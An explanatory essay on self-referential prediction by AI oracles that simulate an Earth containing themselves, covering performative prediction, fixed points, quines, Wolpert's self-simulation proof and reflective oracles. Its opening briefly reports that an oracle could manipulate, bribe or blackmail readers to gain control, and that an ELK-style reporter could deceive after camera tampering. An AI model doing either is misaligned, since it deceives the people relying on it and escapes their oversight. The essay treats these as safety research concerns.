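# Self-reference when a simulated Earth must contain the oracle and its own answers

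## How an answer read from a simulated Earth enters the world it describes

In AI safety research, an oracle is a system that only answers questions, so it affects the world only through its answers. The idea appeals to people who worry about powerful AI systems acting on their own, because an oracle looks easier to contain. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) point out in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* that, however good the containment, people read the answers and act on them, and a clever enough system could use its answers to trick, bribe or blackmail its way to more control. Honest answers also affect the world. When a source that investors trust publishes an honest forecast of a share price, the forecast moves the price.

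A separate worry is that the answer may not be honest. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) imagines an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of it predicts what the vault's camera will show. Another part, the reporter, answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there, and people train it on cases where they already know the answer. Two different reporters would do equally well in that training: one that translates what the predictor has worked out into human terms, and one that works out what a person watching the footage would believe. They give different answers only when, at the time the owner most needs the truth, something has happened that the footage does not show, such as tampering with the camera.

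Some proposals therefore try to do without the reporter. People would instead build a model of Earth, run it forward to the date in question, and look inside. If they can open the simulated vault, they don't have to take an AI's word about the diamond. This only helps if the model is faithful and people can inspect it. The vault's predictor was also a model, but nobody could read its inner workings. Even with a faithful, readable model, the answer still influences the world, because whoever looks it up then acts on it.

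No present system simulates Earth in the detail this would take, but the same logic holds for any predictor whose forecasts people read. Researchers use the term performative prediction for cases where a published forecast changes the outcome it is about, and *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) treats this as the usual case when a prediction concerns people. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) give two examples in *Performative Prediction*. A video site that expects a visitor to like a video displays it prominently, which makes a click more likely. A traffic service that predicts an empty road sends drivers onto it. Price estimates on the property site Zillow also directly affect what houses sell for, according to *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022). As early as 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any economic forecast with enough authority and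 reach would disturb the economy it described, and concluded that economic forecasting was impossible with the tools of theory and statistics alone.

### From the question to the event

Suppose an analyst asks the oracle on Monday what a company's profit for the quarter will be. On Tuesday the oracle's computer runs its model of Earth forward to the end of the quarter. On Wednesday the analyst reads the figure off the model and publishes it. Over the next weeks, investors put money in or pull it out, and customers place or cancel orders. Then the quarter ends and the company books its profit.

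To predict that profit correctly, the model has to start from the world as it stood on Monday and include everything that affects the result. That includes investors, whose actions depend on the published figure, so the model also needs the analyst, the publication and the figure itself. The figure comes from a computer that spent Tuesday running a model of Earth, so the model must contain that computer too, and the simulated computer must arrive at the same figure as the real one. If any of these links is missing, the model describes a different quarter. Without Wednesday's publication, for instance, it predicts the profit the company would make if nobody had published a forecast.

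The answer appears on Wednesday and has its effects afterwards, so nothing runs backwards in time. Oddly, though, Tuesday's computation has to take account of an answer it has not yet produced. Rubi and Johannes write in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that this can lead to an oracle that models a copy of itself, which models another copy in another predicted world, and so on.

### The reaction function and related terms

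Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies, under a rule that made public forecasts partly self-confirming. Once the forecast is public, a company earns 70% of what it would have earned anyway, plus 60% of what the oracle predicted. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earns 4.2 + 0.6p after the oracle announces p.

That formula is the company's *reaction function*, f, which maps an announced answer p to the outcome that follows, f(p). The *baseline* is what happens if nobody gives or reads an answer, here 6. Announcing the baseline makes it false, because f(6) = 7.8. A *self-consistent answer*, or fixed point, is one that remains true after it is announced, so f(p) = p. This company has exactly one, 10.5, since 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. An analyst who publishes the correct figure for the undisturbed company will therefore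 be wrong by 1.8. Publishing 10.5 would give an accurate forecast, even though nothing about the company on Monday, taken by itself, supported a figure that high.

When the question is whether an event will happen, p and f(p) are probabilities. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) describes two simple shapes for f. In drift, the probability of the event moves part of the way from its baseline towards the forecast, as when expecting inflation helps to cause it. In reversion, a forecast close to 0 or 1 pushes the probability back towards 0.5. Suppose a candidate would win with probability 0.9 if nobody published a forecast. If a forecast of 0.9 is published, enough of the candidate's supporters stay at home to lower the probability to about 0.64 under the paper's formula. A forecast of about 0.78 is self-consistent, because publishing it makes the probability of winning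 equal to the forecast.

A *proper scoring rule*, which can be used to train or pay a forecaster, is a way of scoring forecasts under which reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score, provided that the forecast does not affect the outcome. Squared error is a standard example. Someone who believes that a share price will rise with probability 0.7, and reports 0.7, expects a penalty of 0.21. Reporting 0.9 raises the expected penalty to 0.25, and reporting any other number besides 0.7 also raises it. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) notes that developers in effect use another such rule, the logarithmic one, to train large language models. The paper examines what happens to the guarantee of honest reporting when the forecast does affect the outcome. If publishing "certain to rise" would attract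 so many buyers that the price was certain to rise, that forecast would carry no penalty, whatever the price would have done otherwise.

The last distinction is between *conditioning* and *intervening*. Suppose an oracle announces a price rise only when a firm's order book is strong, which is half the time. Without a published forecast, the price rises in 80% of the strong cases and 20% of the weak ones. Publishing a forecast of a rise adds ten percentage points in either case. Conditioning on the announcement means keeping only the cases in which the oracle made it. The order book was strong in all of those, so the price rises 90% of the time. Intervening means setting the announcement to "rise" whatever the state of the order book. The price then rises in 90% of the strong cases and 30% of the weak ones, or 60% overall. The 90% figure from conditioning combines the announcement's effect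 on the price with the evidence it gives about the firm.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, make the same distinction. Learning from data changes only beliefs, whereas releasing a prediction is an act, so their design treats it as an intervention, which may alter estimates of the future but not of the past. In a simulated Earth, this means overwriting the figure on the simulated analyst's screen with p, letting the run continue, and reading off f(p). Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, observes that learning an answer and intervening to set it are equivalent when somebody outside gives the predictor hypothetical answers. They differ only when the predictor also models the process that generates its own report, as it must in a faithful simulated Earth.

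### Three questions inside "what will happen?"

The analyst's question on Monday sounds like a single question, but it can mean at least three things.

The question may be what Armstrong and O'Rourke's company would earn if the oracle's answer had no effect. The true answer to this no-oracle question is 6.

The question may ask what the company will earn once people have read the answer. Heitzig calls this reading self-referential, and under it the only true answer is 10.5.

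The analyst may instead ask what the company would earn if the oracle ran as usual and then nobody saw the result. This unread-answer question is the one behind Armstrong and O'Rourke's main proposal, the counterfactual oracle. With their numbers the answer is 6, the same as for the no-oracle question, but the two answers can differ because people can react to silence. Suppose also that investors have been waiting for Wednesday's figure, and when it never comes, a few of them get nervous and the company earns 5. Then 6, 10.5 and 5 are each the correct answer to a different question. Once the analyst has asked, the baseline is 5, which fits Heitzig's definition of the baseline as the reaction to an empty answer, in effect a refusal.

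The no-oracle question is also vague, because someone has to stipulate how much to remove from the model. Rubi and Johannes point out that if only the oracle is removed, the people in the model still have an important question and every reason to build an oracle and ask it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) leaves open whether its proposed question-answering system would make predictions about a simulated world in which the system does not exist or one in which it exists but has no effect on anything else.

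The no-oracle question and the unread-answer question both avoid the loop, provided that no other copy of the answer gets out, because the figure the analyst eventually reads is not among the causes of what it describes. This makes them attractive, but they describe a world the reader isn't in. Heitzig objects that anyone who asks and then reads the answer knows that the premise "I never learn this answer" is false. An investor deciding on Thursday whether to buy wants to know about the company whose forecast came out on Wednesday, and for that investor 6 and 5 are both wrong.

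### Where the self-referential question can go wrong

The self-referential question keeps the loop, and with it come three difficulties that are easy to run together.

If the oracle can get its answer only by finishing a run that contains a computer finishing the same kind of run, no run ever finishes. That is a problem with the method, and it doesn't show that no answer exists. The company's 10.5 can be found with school algebra. It can also be approached from the baseline by repeatedly putting the result back into the formula, which gives 6, then 7.8, then 8.88, then about 9.53, and gets steadily closer to 10.5. Neither method needs a computer inside a computer. Both are easy because somebody has already written down f. Whether a simulated Earth could offer a similar shortcut is a separate question.

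There may be no answer that would be true once announced, and more computing power doesn't help. Suppose a traffic service can announce only "clear" or "jammed", and most drivers act on what it announces. If it announces "clear", the road fills up, and if it announces "jammed", the road empties. An observer who kept quiet could predict the road's state after either announcement, and could see that neither announcement would come true.

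There may also be several answers that would each come true if announced. When a highly trusted oracle predicts that share prices will rise, people buy and prices rise, but if it had predicted a fall, they would have sold and prices would have fallen. Rubi and Johannes use this case to ask how an oracle should choose. In Heitzig's version, a startup founder asks how likely her company is to succeed, and investors will read the answer too. Announcing 0.1 or 0.9 makes that number come true, and so does announcing 0.8, though only precariously. The facts about the startup don't favour any one of these numbers, so whatever picks the number also helps decide what happens to the company. A forecast of 0.1 would be perfectly accurate even though it left the company with only a one-in-ten chance. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that accurate predictions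 of social events are often undesirable in this way.

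## Whether a computer can simulate an Earth that contains it

Because a faithful simulated Earth includes the oracle's computer, the simulations nest. If the real Earth is level 0 and the simulated one is level 1, the computer at level 1 simulates an Earth at level 2, whose computer simulates an Earth at level 3, and so on. The figure that the real computer prints depends on what investors do at level 1. Their actions depend on the figure they read there, which comes from level 2. No level can be the last, because the computer there would not be doing what the real computer does, and the simulation would no longer be faithful.

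The American philosopher Josiah Royce described the same structure around 1900 in his essay *The One, the Many, and the Infinite*. He imagined somebody levelling a piece of ground in England and drawing on it a map of England that is exact down to the smallest marking. The map is now one of the markings on English soil, so it has to appear on the map, and the smaller map has to contain a still smaller one. A last map, with no further map inside it, would mean that the mapmaker had failed. Royce admitted that nobody could build such a thing. If the map were 600 metres long, about a thousandth of the length of England, the map inside it would be 60 centimetres long and the next one 0.6 millimetres. The sixth would have to be smaller than an atom.

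Royce did not think this made the idea absurd. One short instruction, to draw an exact map of England in England, determines every map in the series. The essay connects this with the mathematician Richard Dedekind's definition of an infinite collection as one whose members can be paired one-to-one with the members of only part of it. The whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on can be paired this way with the even numbers 2, 4, 6 and so on, but no finite collection can be paired with only part of itself. An exact map of England drawn in England would therefore need infinitely many details.

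A program can contain a complete description of itself, so the need for one does not by itself prevent a finite computer from simulating an Earth that contains it. Whether the computer would run out of memory or time is a separate question.

### A program that contains its own description

The argument for the logical claim is that a program's description of itself would have to include the description, and a description of that description, and would never end. Here is a three-line program, in the language Python, that gets round this:

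```
s = 's = %r\nme = s %% s\nprint(len(me))'
me = s % s
print(len(me))
```

The first line stores text under the name `s`. This text is a copy of the whole program with a gap, written `%r`, where the text itself belongs. (`\n` stands for a line break and `%%` for a percent sign.) The second line fills the gap with the same text, in quotation marks, and calls the result `me`, which is an exact copy of the program. The third line counts the characters in `me` and prints 67, the program's length including its two line breaks.

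The program is finite because it stores an incomplete description of itself and a rule for completing it. Royce's mapmaker could similarly leave a blank patch and write beside it, "Put a copy of this map here, a thousand times smaller." The note takes up finite space, and a reader who follows it can recover as many nested maps as they like.

A program can carry out any computable task on its own text, not just count the characters. The logician Stephen Kleene proved this in 1938, and the result is now known as Kleene's second recursion theorem. For any task Q that a computer can carry out on an input x and the text of a program y, there is a program e that, when given x, carries out Q on x and e's own text.

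1. Write a routine S that takes the text of any program t needing two inputs, and returns a new program in which t's own text is already in place as the first input. S only edits text and never runs t, so it always finishes.
2. Write a program k that takes two inputs, t and x. It works out S(t), then carries out Q on x and S(t).
3. Let e be S(k). When somebody gives e an input x, it runs k with k's own text as the first input. So k works out S(k), which is e, and carries out Q on x and e.

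In the Python example, the text with the gap corresponds to k, filling the gap corresponds to S, and the finished program is e.

The theorem gives a program its own text, but it does not guarantee that the program stops. Suppose the task is "run program y on x and add 1 to its answer". By the theorem, some program e runs itself on x and adds 1 to its own answer. If e produced an answer, that answer would be one more than itself, so e never produces one. An oracle that tried to compute its own answer by running its own code would get stuck in a similar way, even when a self-consistent answer exists.

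### Wolpert's universe with a computer inside it

In *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, David Wolpert (2024) uses Kleene's theorem to prove that a universe can contain a computer that simulates that universe, including itself. The model universe consists of the computer and its environment, and time passes in steps. An evolution function g gives the state of both after a time Δt, starting from the environment's initial state w and the computer's initial program n.

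The proof rests on two main assumptions. The first is that an ordinary computer with enough time and memory can calculate g. The second is that the computer inside the universe can run any program once it has read in the state of its surroundings, adding memory as needed. Wolpert also assumes that the universe is deterministic, though a supply of random digits would allow for chance, and that its environment has finitely many states. The paper does not assume that our universe meets these conditions.

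The simulation is hard to start because the initial state of the universe includes the computer's program, and the choice of program depends on that initial state. Wolpert writes this as an equation with the unknown program on both sides. Kleene's theorem shows that the equation has a solution, though Wolpert notes that one might suspect otherwise. The task is to calculate the state of the universe at Δt, given that the environment began as w and the computer began with program y. The theorem yields a program that does this calculation with itself as y.

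Someone who loads that program and lets it read its surroundings will eventually get the complete state of the universe at Δt, including what the computer was doing then. Since g always has a value, the program always stops. The same program works for any initial state of the environment, but a different Δt generally requires a different program.

Wolpert also proves that the program always finishes later than the moment it describes. Suppose that by noon on Friday it had finished computing the state of the universe at noon on Friday. The computer's memory would hold that output at noon, so the output would have to describe both the environment and that entire memory. A memory of 1,000 digits would need to store a full record of those 1,000 digits and still have room for the rest of the universe.

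A self-simulation can also be much less impressive than it sounds. In one of Wolpert's examples, the computer stores the initial state of its surroundings, does nothing but count until Δt, and afterwards works out what the surroundings were like at Δt. Its own state at Δt is easy to fill in because it had only been counting. Wolpert describes this as a mild sort of cheating, but it satisfies the definition.

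So it is not contradictory for a computer to simulate a world that contains it. But an oracle must also answer before the event it predicts. In Wolpert's proof, the output arrives after the moment it describes, so nobody could have read it beforehand and it cannot have helped cause that moment. The analyst wants the profit figure on Wednesday, weeks before the quarter ends. The proof of delay does not rule this out, because it applies only when the output is the complete state of the universe, and the analyst is asking for a single number.

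Wolpert derives some impossibility results from Rice's theorem. The theorem concerns properties that depend only on what a program computes, not on how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. Since a program for g specifies a universe, the theorem applies to universes too. No general procedure can decide which universes a given universe can simulate, which ones can simulate it, or which ones can simulate themselves. Nor can any general procedure decide whether a universe's simulation of itself will stay accurate forever or fail after a certain time. For these results, Wolpert lets the environment have infinitely many states.

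Rice's theorem rules out a test that works for every universe, but people who want to build one simulated Earth need an argument about only that one, and they might still find it. They care more about how long the calculation would take, which Wolpert leaves open except for showing that it finishes late.

### Memory and time

A computer with M bits of memory can be in 2^M different states. An Earth that contains the computer and even one other switch can be in at least 2^(M+1) states, so the computer cannot store a different record for each possible state of that Earth. But the oracle only has to describe the Earth that actually exists, and parts of it may have short descriptions, as a memory full of zeros does.

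Time is a harder limit. Suppose that simulating everything on Earth except the oracle's computer, up to the end of the quarter, takes 9 hours of computing. The simulation must also reproduce the work of the oracle's computer. Each simulated step takes at least one real step, so simulating an hour of that work takes the real computer at least an hour. If the whole run takes R hours and finishes before the quarter ends, the simulated computer also runs for R hours. R would then have to be at least 9 + R, which is impossible. Running the real computer for another hour doesn't help, because the simulated one then runs an hour longer too. Neither does buying a second machine, because it is also on Earth and the simulation must include its work.

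The contradiction goes away if the run can finish after the quarter ends. Suppose the quarter ends in 100 hours. The simulation then has to reproduce only the computer's first 100 hours of work, which takes 100 hours, and simulating the rest of the world takes another 9. The run finishes after 109 hours, 9 hours too late to be a forecast. It could keep pace with real time only if simulating the rest of the world took no time.

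To finish early, the computer would have to simulate its own work faster than it did the work. If an hour of the oracle's work took k hours to simulate, the run would last 9/(1 − k) hours. That is 10 hours when k is 0.1, 18 hours when it is 0.5 and 90 hours when it is 0.9. A k below 1 is possible if the oracle's program is repetitive or wasteful, like the counting program above. But designers who knew a quicker way to get the same result would presumably use it in the real oracle, and the computer would then have to simulate that quicker program.

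*Probability and consequences of living inside a computer simulation* (2020) argues that simulations can be nested only to a finite number of levels, because each level runs on computing power from the level above. As the simulated people start running simulations of their own, the outermost simulation slows down unless its operators give it more power. The people inside would not notice, because their clocks would slow down along with everything else. But an analyst using an oracle is outside the simulation, so the slowdown could delay the answer past the analyst's deadline.

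### A dispute about AI systems that simulate their own future

Participants in an online discussion of AI safety argued over this limit while looking for backup plans in case powerful AI turned out to be easy to build. One suggested having an AI simulate the whole Earth many times, years or decades ahead, with different random numbers each time. A team of people would then pick the best outcome and release it into the real world.

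Another participant objected that the AI could not simulate any future containing itself or an equally capable AI, because it would have to simulate that system faster than real time. If the AI kept improving itself, it would also have to simulate its smarter future self. It might be able to simulate futures in which it shut down after finishing the simulations, but in many of those someone else would eventually switch on another AI, and the simulation could go no further.

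A third participant replied that this held only if the AI used a large share of the available computing resources. An AI that needed 1% of the memory could run 99 copies of itself in parallel, each trying a different way to solve the same problem, and stop as soon as one succeeded. The objector rightly thought this was a different matter. Ninety-nine copies can search for a solution faster than one, but a copy that repeats the original's steps at the same speed will not reach the result before the original does.

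The objector distinguished emulation, which leaves nothing out, from simulation, which simplifies, and conceded that an AI could simulate a world containing itself. People do this all the time, for instance when they plan the coming week. But the objector held that, barring exotic physics, no system could emulate itself or anything containing itself faster than real time, which fits the argument above about the computation required. The objector still doubted whether anyone should trust a simplified simulation to choose the future of the Earth, since a small mistake there could be disastrous, unlike one in a weather forecast.

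### Ways to stop the nesting, and what they cost

Leaving the oracle out of the model is the simplest way to stop the nesting. *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) points out that a simulation of a universe does not need to include the computer running it, so that computer causes no recursion. The recursion returns if the simulated people run such a simulation themselves. Even if they never do, the model can only answer questions about an Earth without the oracle.

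A model can instead keep the oracle and simulate the Earth in less detail. It doesn't need to simulate every atom to predict a company's profit, and it can become cruder at deeper levels. Suppose the designers of the company forecast allow ten levels of nesting and have the innermost computer display the baseline of 6. The outermost computer then prints 10.47, close to the self-consistent 10.5. Each level reduces the error to 60% of the error in the level below, because a unit of forecast adds only 0.6 to profits. If people overreacted, so that a unit of forecast added two units of profit, each level would double the error, and ten levels would multiply it by 1,024. Ten levels also require simulating the rest of the Earth ten times, which takes at least 90 hours if each simulation takes 9.

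This is relevant to another online argument, about idealised predictors that contain approximate copies of themselves. One side warned that small errors at each level might add up until the result looked nothing like the exact case. The other pointed out that chess programs can play quite well even when they assume random moves deep in their search. The company example suggests that either side can be right, depending on how strongly each level responds to the one below it.

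A third option is to replace the oracle's computation with a short summary of its behaviour. Investors react to the figure on the screen, and perhaps to how long it took to appear, but not to the operations inside the computer. The model could therefore include a box that uses a certain amount of electricity on Tuesday and displays a figure on Wednesday. Simulating the box takes almost no time, so k is close to zero. However, the designers have to be sure that the summary includes everything that affects the profit. It would be incomplete if, for example, an engineer read the log files on Tuesday night and bought shares. The summary also has to include the figure on the screen, which is what the oracle is meant to calculate.

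The designers can deal with this by treating the figure as an unknown, p. They intervene to set the figure on the simulated screen to p, and the run outputs f(p). No simulated computer has to calculate p, so each run contains no further simulation and takes about 9 hours. The designers then look for a value of p for which f(p) = p.

To see that this replaces the whole nest, write a₀ for the figure the real computer prints, a₁ for the figure on the screen at level 1, a₂ for the one at level 2, and so on. The figure at each level is the profit that follows when people read the figure one level down, which gives an endless list of equations:

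a₀ = f(a₁), a₁ = f(a₂), a₂ = f(a₃), …

In a faithful model, the computer at every level displays the same figure as the real one. All the a's are therefore equal, and if p is their common value, every equation in the list becomes

f(p) = p.

Mathematicians use the same method to evaluate endless expressions such as √(2 + √(2 + √(2 + …))). If the whole expression has a value x, then the part under the first root sign is 2 plus a copy of the whole expression, so x = √(2 + x). Solving this equation gives x = 2 without the need to compute infinitely many roots.

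To solve the equation, the designers need to know how people would react to figures that the oracle may never announce. A probability in whole percentages has 101 possible values, and trying them all at 9 hours each would take about 38 days on one machine. If f is smooth, fewer runs are often enough. A written report is much harder, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^4000 possible texts of 1,000 words, and a small change of wording might alter how readers react. If several oracles publish forecasts that affect one another's subjects, each oracle adds an unknown and an equation. Although the equation removes the endless nesting, it may have no solution or more than one.

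## Whether an answer can stay true once it is announced

The equation f(p) = p can fail to have a solution even for a device that a beginner could program. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a box with a red light and a green light. When someone feeds it a prediction of which light it will flash, it flashes the other one.

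Neither prediction can come true, just as "clear" and "jammed" both failed for the traffic service. Having a hundred lights would make no difference, because the box could still flash any light except the predicted one. People can also behave like the box. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, models this as a game in which a scientist publishes a predicted value and an agent then chooses the actual value. An agent who wants the prediction to fail can always choose a different value.

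This seems to conflict with determinism, the view that the laws of nature and the complete state of the universe at one time fix everything that happens later. In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew the complete state and could calculate the whole future. If such an intellect lived in our universe, it could apparently work out which light the box would flash, but if it had to give the box its prediction, the prediction would be wrong.

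Ismael replies that determinism does not imply that anyone inside the universe could be such a predictor. The future follows from the total state of the universe, so something a predictor hasn't heard of might still interfere, however many facts it collects. Under relativity, a signal that is now almost a light-day away can reach the box by tomorrow, but nobody near the box can know about it today. Somebody outside the universe could know the total state and calculate everything, but would not be feeding predictions to the box.

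On its own, this reply doesn't explain why an engineer standing next to the box would fail. Distant signals hardly affect an ordinary box, and the engineer may have its circuit diagram. The engineer fails because the box acts only after it receives the prediction, which makes the prediction one of the causes of the flash, as Ismael also points out. The engineer still knows what would follow each prediction, which is all there is to know about f, so the box limits only what anyone can truthfully announce to it.

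### The dispute about public predictions

Economists and philosophers argued about whether a public forecast can stay true long before anyone proposed an AI oracle. Morgenstern's 1928 book used the story of Sherlock Holmes fleeing by train from Professor Moriarty. If Holmes expects Moriarty to wait at the last station, Holmes should get off earlier. But Moriarty can expect that, Holmes can expect Moriarty to expect it, and so on. A forecaster who corrects a forecast for the public's reaction faces a similar regress, because the public then reacts to the corrected forecast. Morgenstern's other objections to forecasting, according to *It Is “In Principle” Impossible to Use Economic Theory and Statistics* (2020), included small and uneven samples of data, which would spoil a secret forecast just as much as a public one.

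In 1957 the philosopher Karl Popper called the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect", after the prophecy that helped cause the killing it foretold. One example was a forecast that share prices would rise for three days and then fall. Everyone would sell on the third day, so prices would fall earlier than forecast.

These examples show that publishing a forecast can make it false, but not that publication would make every possible forecast false. In Popper's example, a forecast that prices would fall today might well come true.

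Publishing a forecast can make it false. In an example that Harel takes from the philosopher Roger Buck, an economist foresees a glut of wheat and publishes a forecast of low prices. Farmers read it and plant other crops, so the glut never comes. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved that a correct public forecast nevertheless exists under fairly general conditions. Herbert Simon published a similar proof for elections in the same year.

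Suppose that without a forecast, farmers expect a price of $160 a tonne, plant too much wheat and end up with $100. If the economist publishes a forecast of p dollars and the farmers believe it, the price will be 180 − 0.5p. Publishing $100 leads to a price of $130. Correcting the forecast to $130 encourages more planting and leads to a price of $115. But a forecast of $120 is accurate, because it leads to a price of $120.

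The general proof for a single number requires the quantity to have a lower and an upper limit, which we can call 0 and 1. It also requires f to be continuous, meaning that the outcome never jumps as the forecast gradually changes.

1. Let g(p) = f(p) − p, the amount by which the outcome exceeds the forecast.
2. At p = 0, g is zero or more, because no outcome lies below 0.
3. At p = 1, g is zero or less, because no outcome lies above 1.
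4. Since f is continuous, so is g. By the intermediate value theorem, a continuous function can't get from one side of zero to the other without passing through zero. So g(p) = 0 for some p, and there f(p) = p.

This proof does not show that repeated corrections converge. If f(p) = 1 − p, a forecaster who starts at 0.9 corrects the forecast to 0.1, then back to 0.9, and so on forever. A forecast of 0.5 would be correct. Morgenstern's regress can therefore be endless even when a self-consistent answer exists.

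Both limits and continuity matter. If a company always earned 1 more than the forecast, with no upper limit, every forecast would be 1 too low. The box with two lights has limits but no continuity, because there is nothing between "red" and "green".

Grunberg and Modigliani thought that the world normally meets their conditions. They claim only that a correct public forecast is possible if a correct private one is (quoted in Rochberg 1967, *Some Comments on the Problem of Self-Affecting Predictions*), and they leave open whether private forecasts of society can be correct. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera 2023) adds that forecasters may never find the correct public forecast, because they would need to know f, including how much people will believe them. A faithful simulated Earth would remove this difficulty by supplying f.

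### Forecasts of several outcomes

A forecast for an election with three candidates consists of three probabilities that add up to 1. The possible forecasts form a triangle, and each corner is a forecast that one candidate is certain to win. Each additional candidate adds a dimension to the shape.

The intermediate value theorem no longer applies, but a theorem that the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer proved around 1910 does. Under Brouwer's theorem, every continuous function from a closed, bounded and convex region to itself has at least one fixed point. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Without convexity, there may be no fixed point. A quarter turn of a flat ring, for example, moves every point, because the ring doesn't include the centre, which would stay still in a full disc.

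The triangle of forecasts is closed, bounded and convex. So if the true probabilities change continuously with the published ones, at least one forecast for the three candidates stays true once it is published. The same argument covers a list of company profits if each profit has an upper and a lower limit.

### Is it realistic to assume continuity?

The mathematician Karl Egil Aubert objected in 1982 that Simon's proof treats votes as continuous even though they come in whole numbers. In Harel's illustration, a town with ten voters can give a candidate 40% or 50% of the vote, but not 45%. Øfsti and Østerberg's *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982) also attacked Simon's use of Brouwer's theorem. Harel reports that part of their case was that voters see rounded percentages, so they can't react to small differences. Simon returned to the subject in *On the possibility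 of accurate public prediction* (1997), and a year later the cosmologist John Barrow insisted in a letter to *Times Higher Education* that Brouwer's theorem does not apply to discrete things like choices.

The critics are right that the theorem doesn't strictly apply, but often some forecast is still nearly correct. Suppose that when a newspaper in the ten-voter town forecasts k votes for a candidate, for any k up to 9, she gets 9 − k. A forecast of 4 gives her 5 votes and a forecast of 5 gives her 4. No forecast is exactly right, but these two miss by only one vote. In general, if raising the forecast by one vote never moves the result by more than m votes, some forecast is wrong by at most (m + 1)/2 votes. As in the earlier proof, the difference between result and forecast starts at zero or above and ends at zero or below. It changes by at most m + 1 at each step, so when it changes sign,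 the forecast on one side of the change must be within (m + 1)/2 votes of the result.

Large jumps are a more serious problem. Harel cites the sociologist Richard Henshel's example of shops that charge $39.99 because many customers refuse to pay $40. But the direction of the jump matters. Suppose a bank run has a probability of 0.2 after any forecast below 0.5, and 0.9 after any forecast of 0.5 or more. Forecasts of 0.2 and 0.9 are then both self-consistent. If the two probabilities are swapped, no forecast is self-consistent. As long as a higher forecast never lowers the resulting probability, a self-consistent forecast exists no matter how many jumps there are. Heitzig uses a more general version of this result, due to the logician Alfred Tarski, to construct answers that are sets of probabilities.

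So when the forecast is a single number within fixed limits, some forecast will stay true unless people react against it abruptly. One contrarian may well do that, but a crowd of them usually won't. Palacio-Vera calls people who do the opposite of what they expect others to do "hermits", and people who do the same "trackers". Drivers avoiding traffic are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. Suppose each of 1,000 drivers takes a road only if the forecast share of drivers on it, p, is below a personal limit, and these limits are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each driver's decision changes abruptly, but the share on the road is very nearly 1 − p, which changes smoothly. A traffic service that could announce only "clear" or "jammed" might always be wrong about this road, but it would be right if it could announce that half the drivers will take it.

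Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied a model of a whole economy under uncertainty. In this model, a statistically correct public forecast could fail to exist unless it was based on a very narrow class of data, even when the economy was otherwise well behaved.

Harel also argues that people can react in ways no scientist could foresee. If a physicist announces that an asteroid will hit the Earth, an engineer might invent a way to deflect it, and nobody could have written down f beforehand. This is a good objection to human forecasters, but it is weaker against a faithful simulated Earth, which would contain the engineer and the invention, though a cruder model might leave them out.

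Grunberg and Modigliani accepted that people who set out to falsify a forecast could always do so, but they thought such cases unimportant in practice. Harel disagrees. Wheat growers who dislike a government's price cap might grow less than its economist predicted, even at some cost to themselves, to make the economist look incompetent and get the minister to raise the price. Harel suggests this could explain some shortages that follow price caps. The explanation is plausible, but firms would hide such a scheme, and Harel has no confirmed case.

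### What probabilities do for the contrarian

An oracle facing the box with two lights might announce a probability p of red instead of a colour. Whether this helps depends on how the box reacts. If it flashes red whenever p is below 0.5 and green otherwise, every forecast is still wrong. For example, announcing 0.49 makes red certain, while announcing 0.5 makes it impossible. But if the box flashes red with probability 1 − p, a forecast of 0.5 is correct.

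The oracle can also supply the randomness by tossing a coin to decide whether to type "red" or "green". The box does the opposite, so red flashes half the time, and an onlooker who expected red with probability 0.5 assigned the correct probability. In 1944 Morgenstern and the mathematician John von Neumann solved the problem of Holmes and Moriarty in a similar way. Each man chooses his station at random, with odds set so that neither can gain by working out the other's odds.

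However, the forecast contains almost no information. Under squared error, a forecast of 0.5 always has a penalty of 0.25, which somebody who knew nothing about the box could also achieve. In the coin-tossing version, every colour the oracle types is wrong and only the odds are right, and checking the odds takes many flashes. The method also fails if the box has access to the odds and can react to them instead of to the typed colour.

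### Reflective oracles

In 2015 the AI safety researchers Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano extended the coin-tossing idea to computer programs that can ask questions about one another and about themselves. They called the device that answers these questions a reflective oracle. This is "oracle" in the sense used in the theory of computation, a black box that answers questions an ordinary program may be unable to answer.

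Each program outputs 0 or 1, and may toss coins and consult the oracle along the way. It can ask whether the probability that some program M outputs 1 is greater than a threshold t. For programs that always stop, the rules are:

- If the probability is above t, the oracle answers yes.
- If the probability is below t, it answers no.
- If the probability is exactly t, it may answer at random, with any odds.

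Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program's own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 0.5. It outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Let q be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If q were above 0.5, this probability would be below the threshold, and the oracle would always have to answer no, making q zero. If q were below 0.5, the oracle would always have to answer yes, making q one. Both cases are contradictory, so q must be 0.5. The program then outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.5, and the rules allow the oracle to answer randomly. With a threshold of 0.7, the oracle must answer yes with probability 0.3.

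It is less obvious that one set of odds can satisfy the rules for all programs at once. Brouwer's theorem isn't enough, because it requires each point to be sent to a single point, and the rules sometimes allow a range of odds. The mathematician Shizuo Kakutani proved a suitable generalisation in 1941. It applies when each point of a closed, bounded and convex region is assigned a non-empty, convex set of points in the region. If, whenever a sequence of points converges and points chosen from their sets also converge, the second limit belongs to the set assigned to the first, then some point belongs to its own set.

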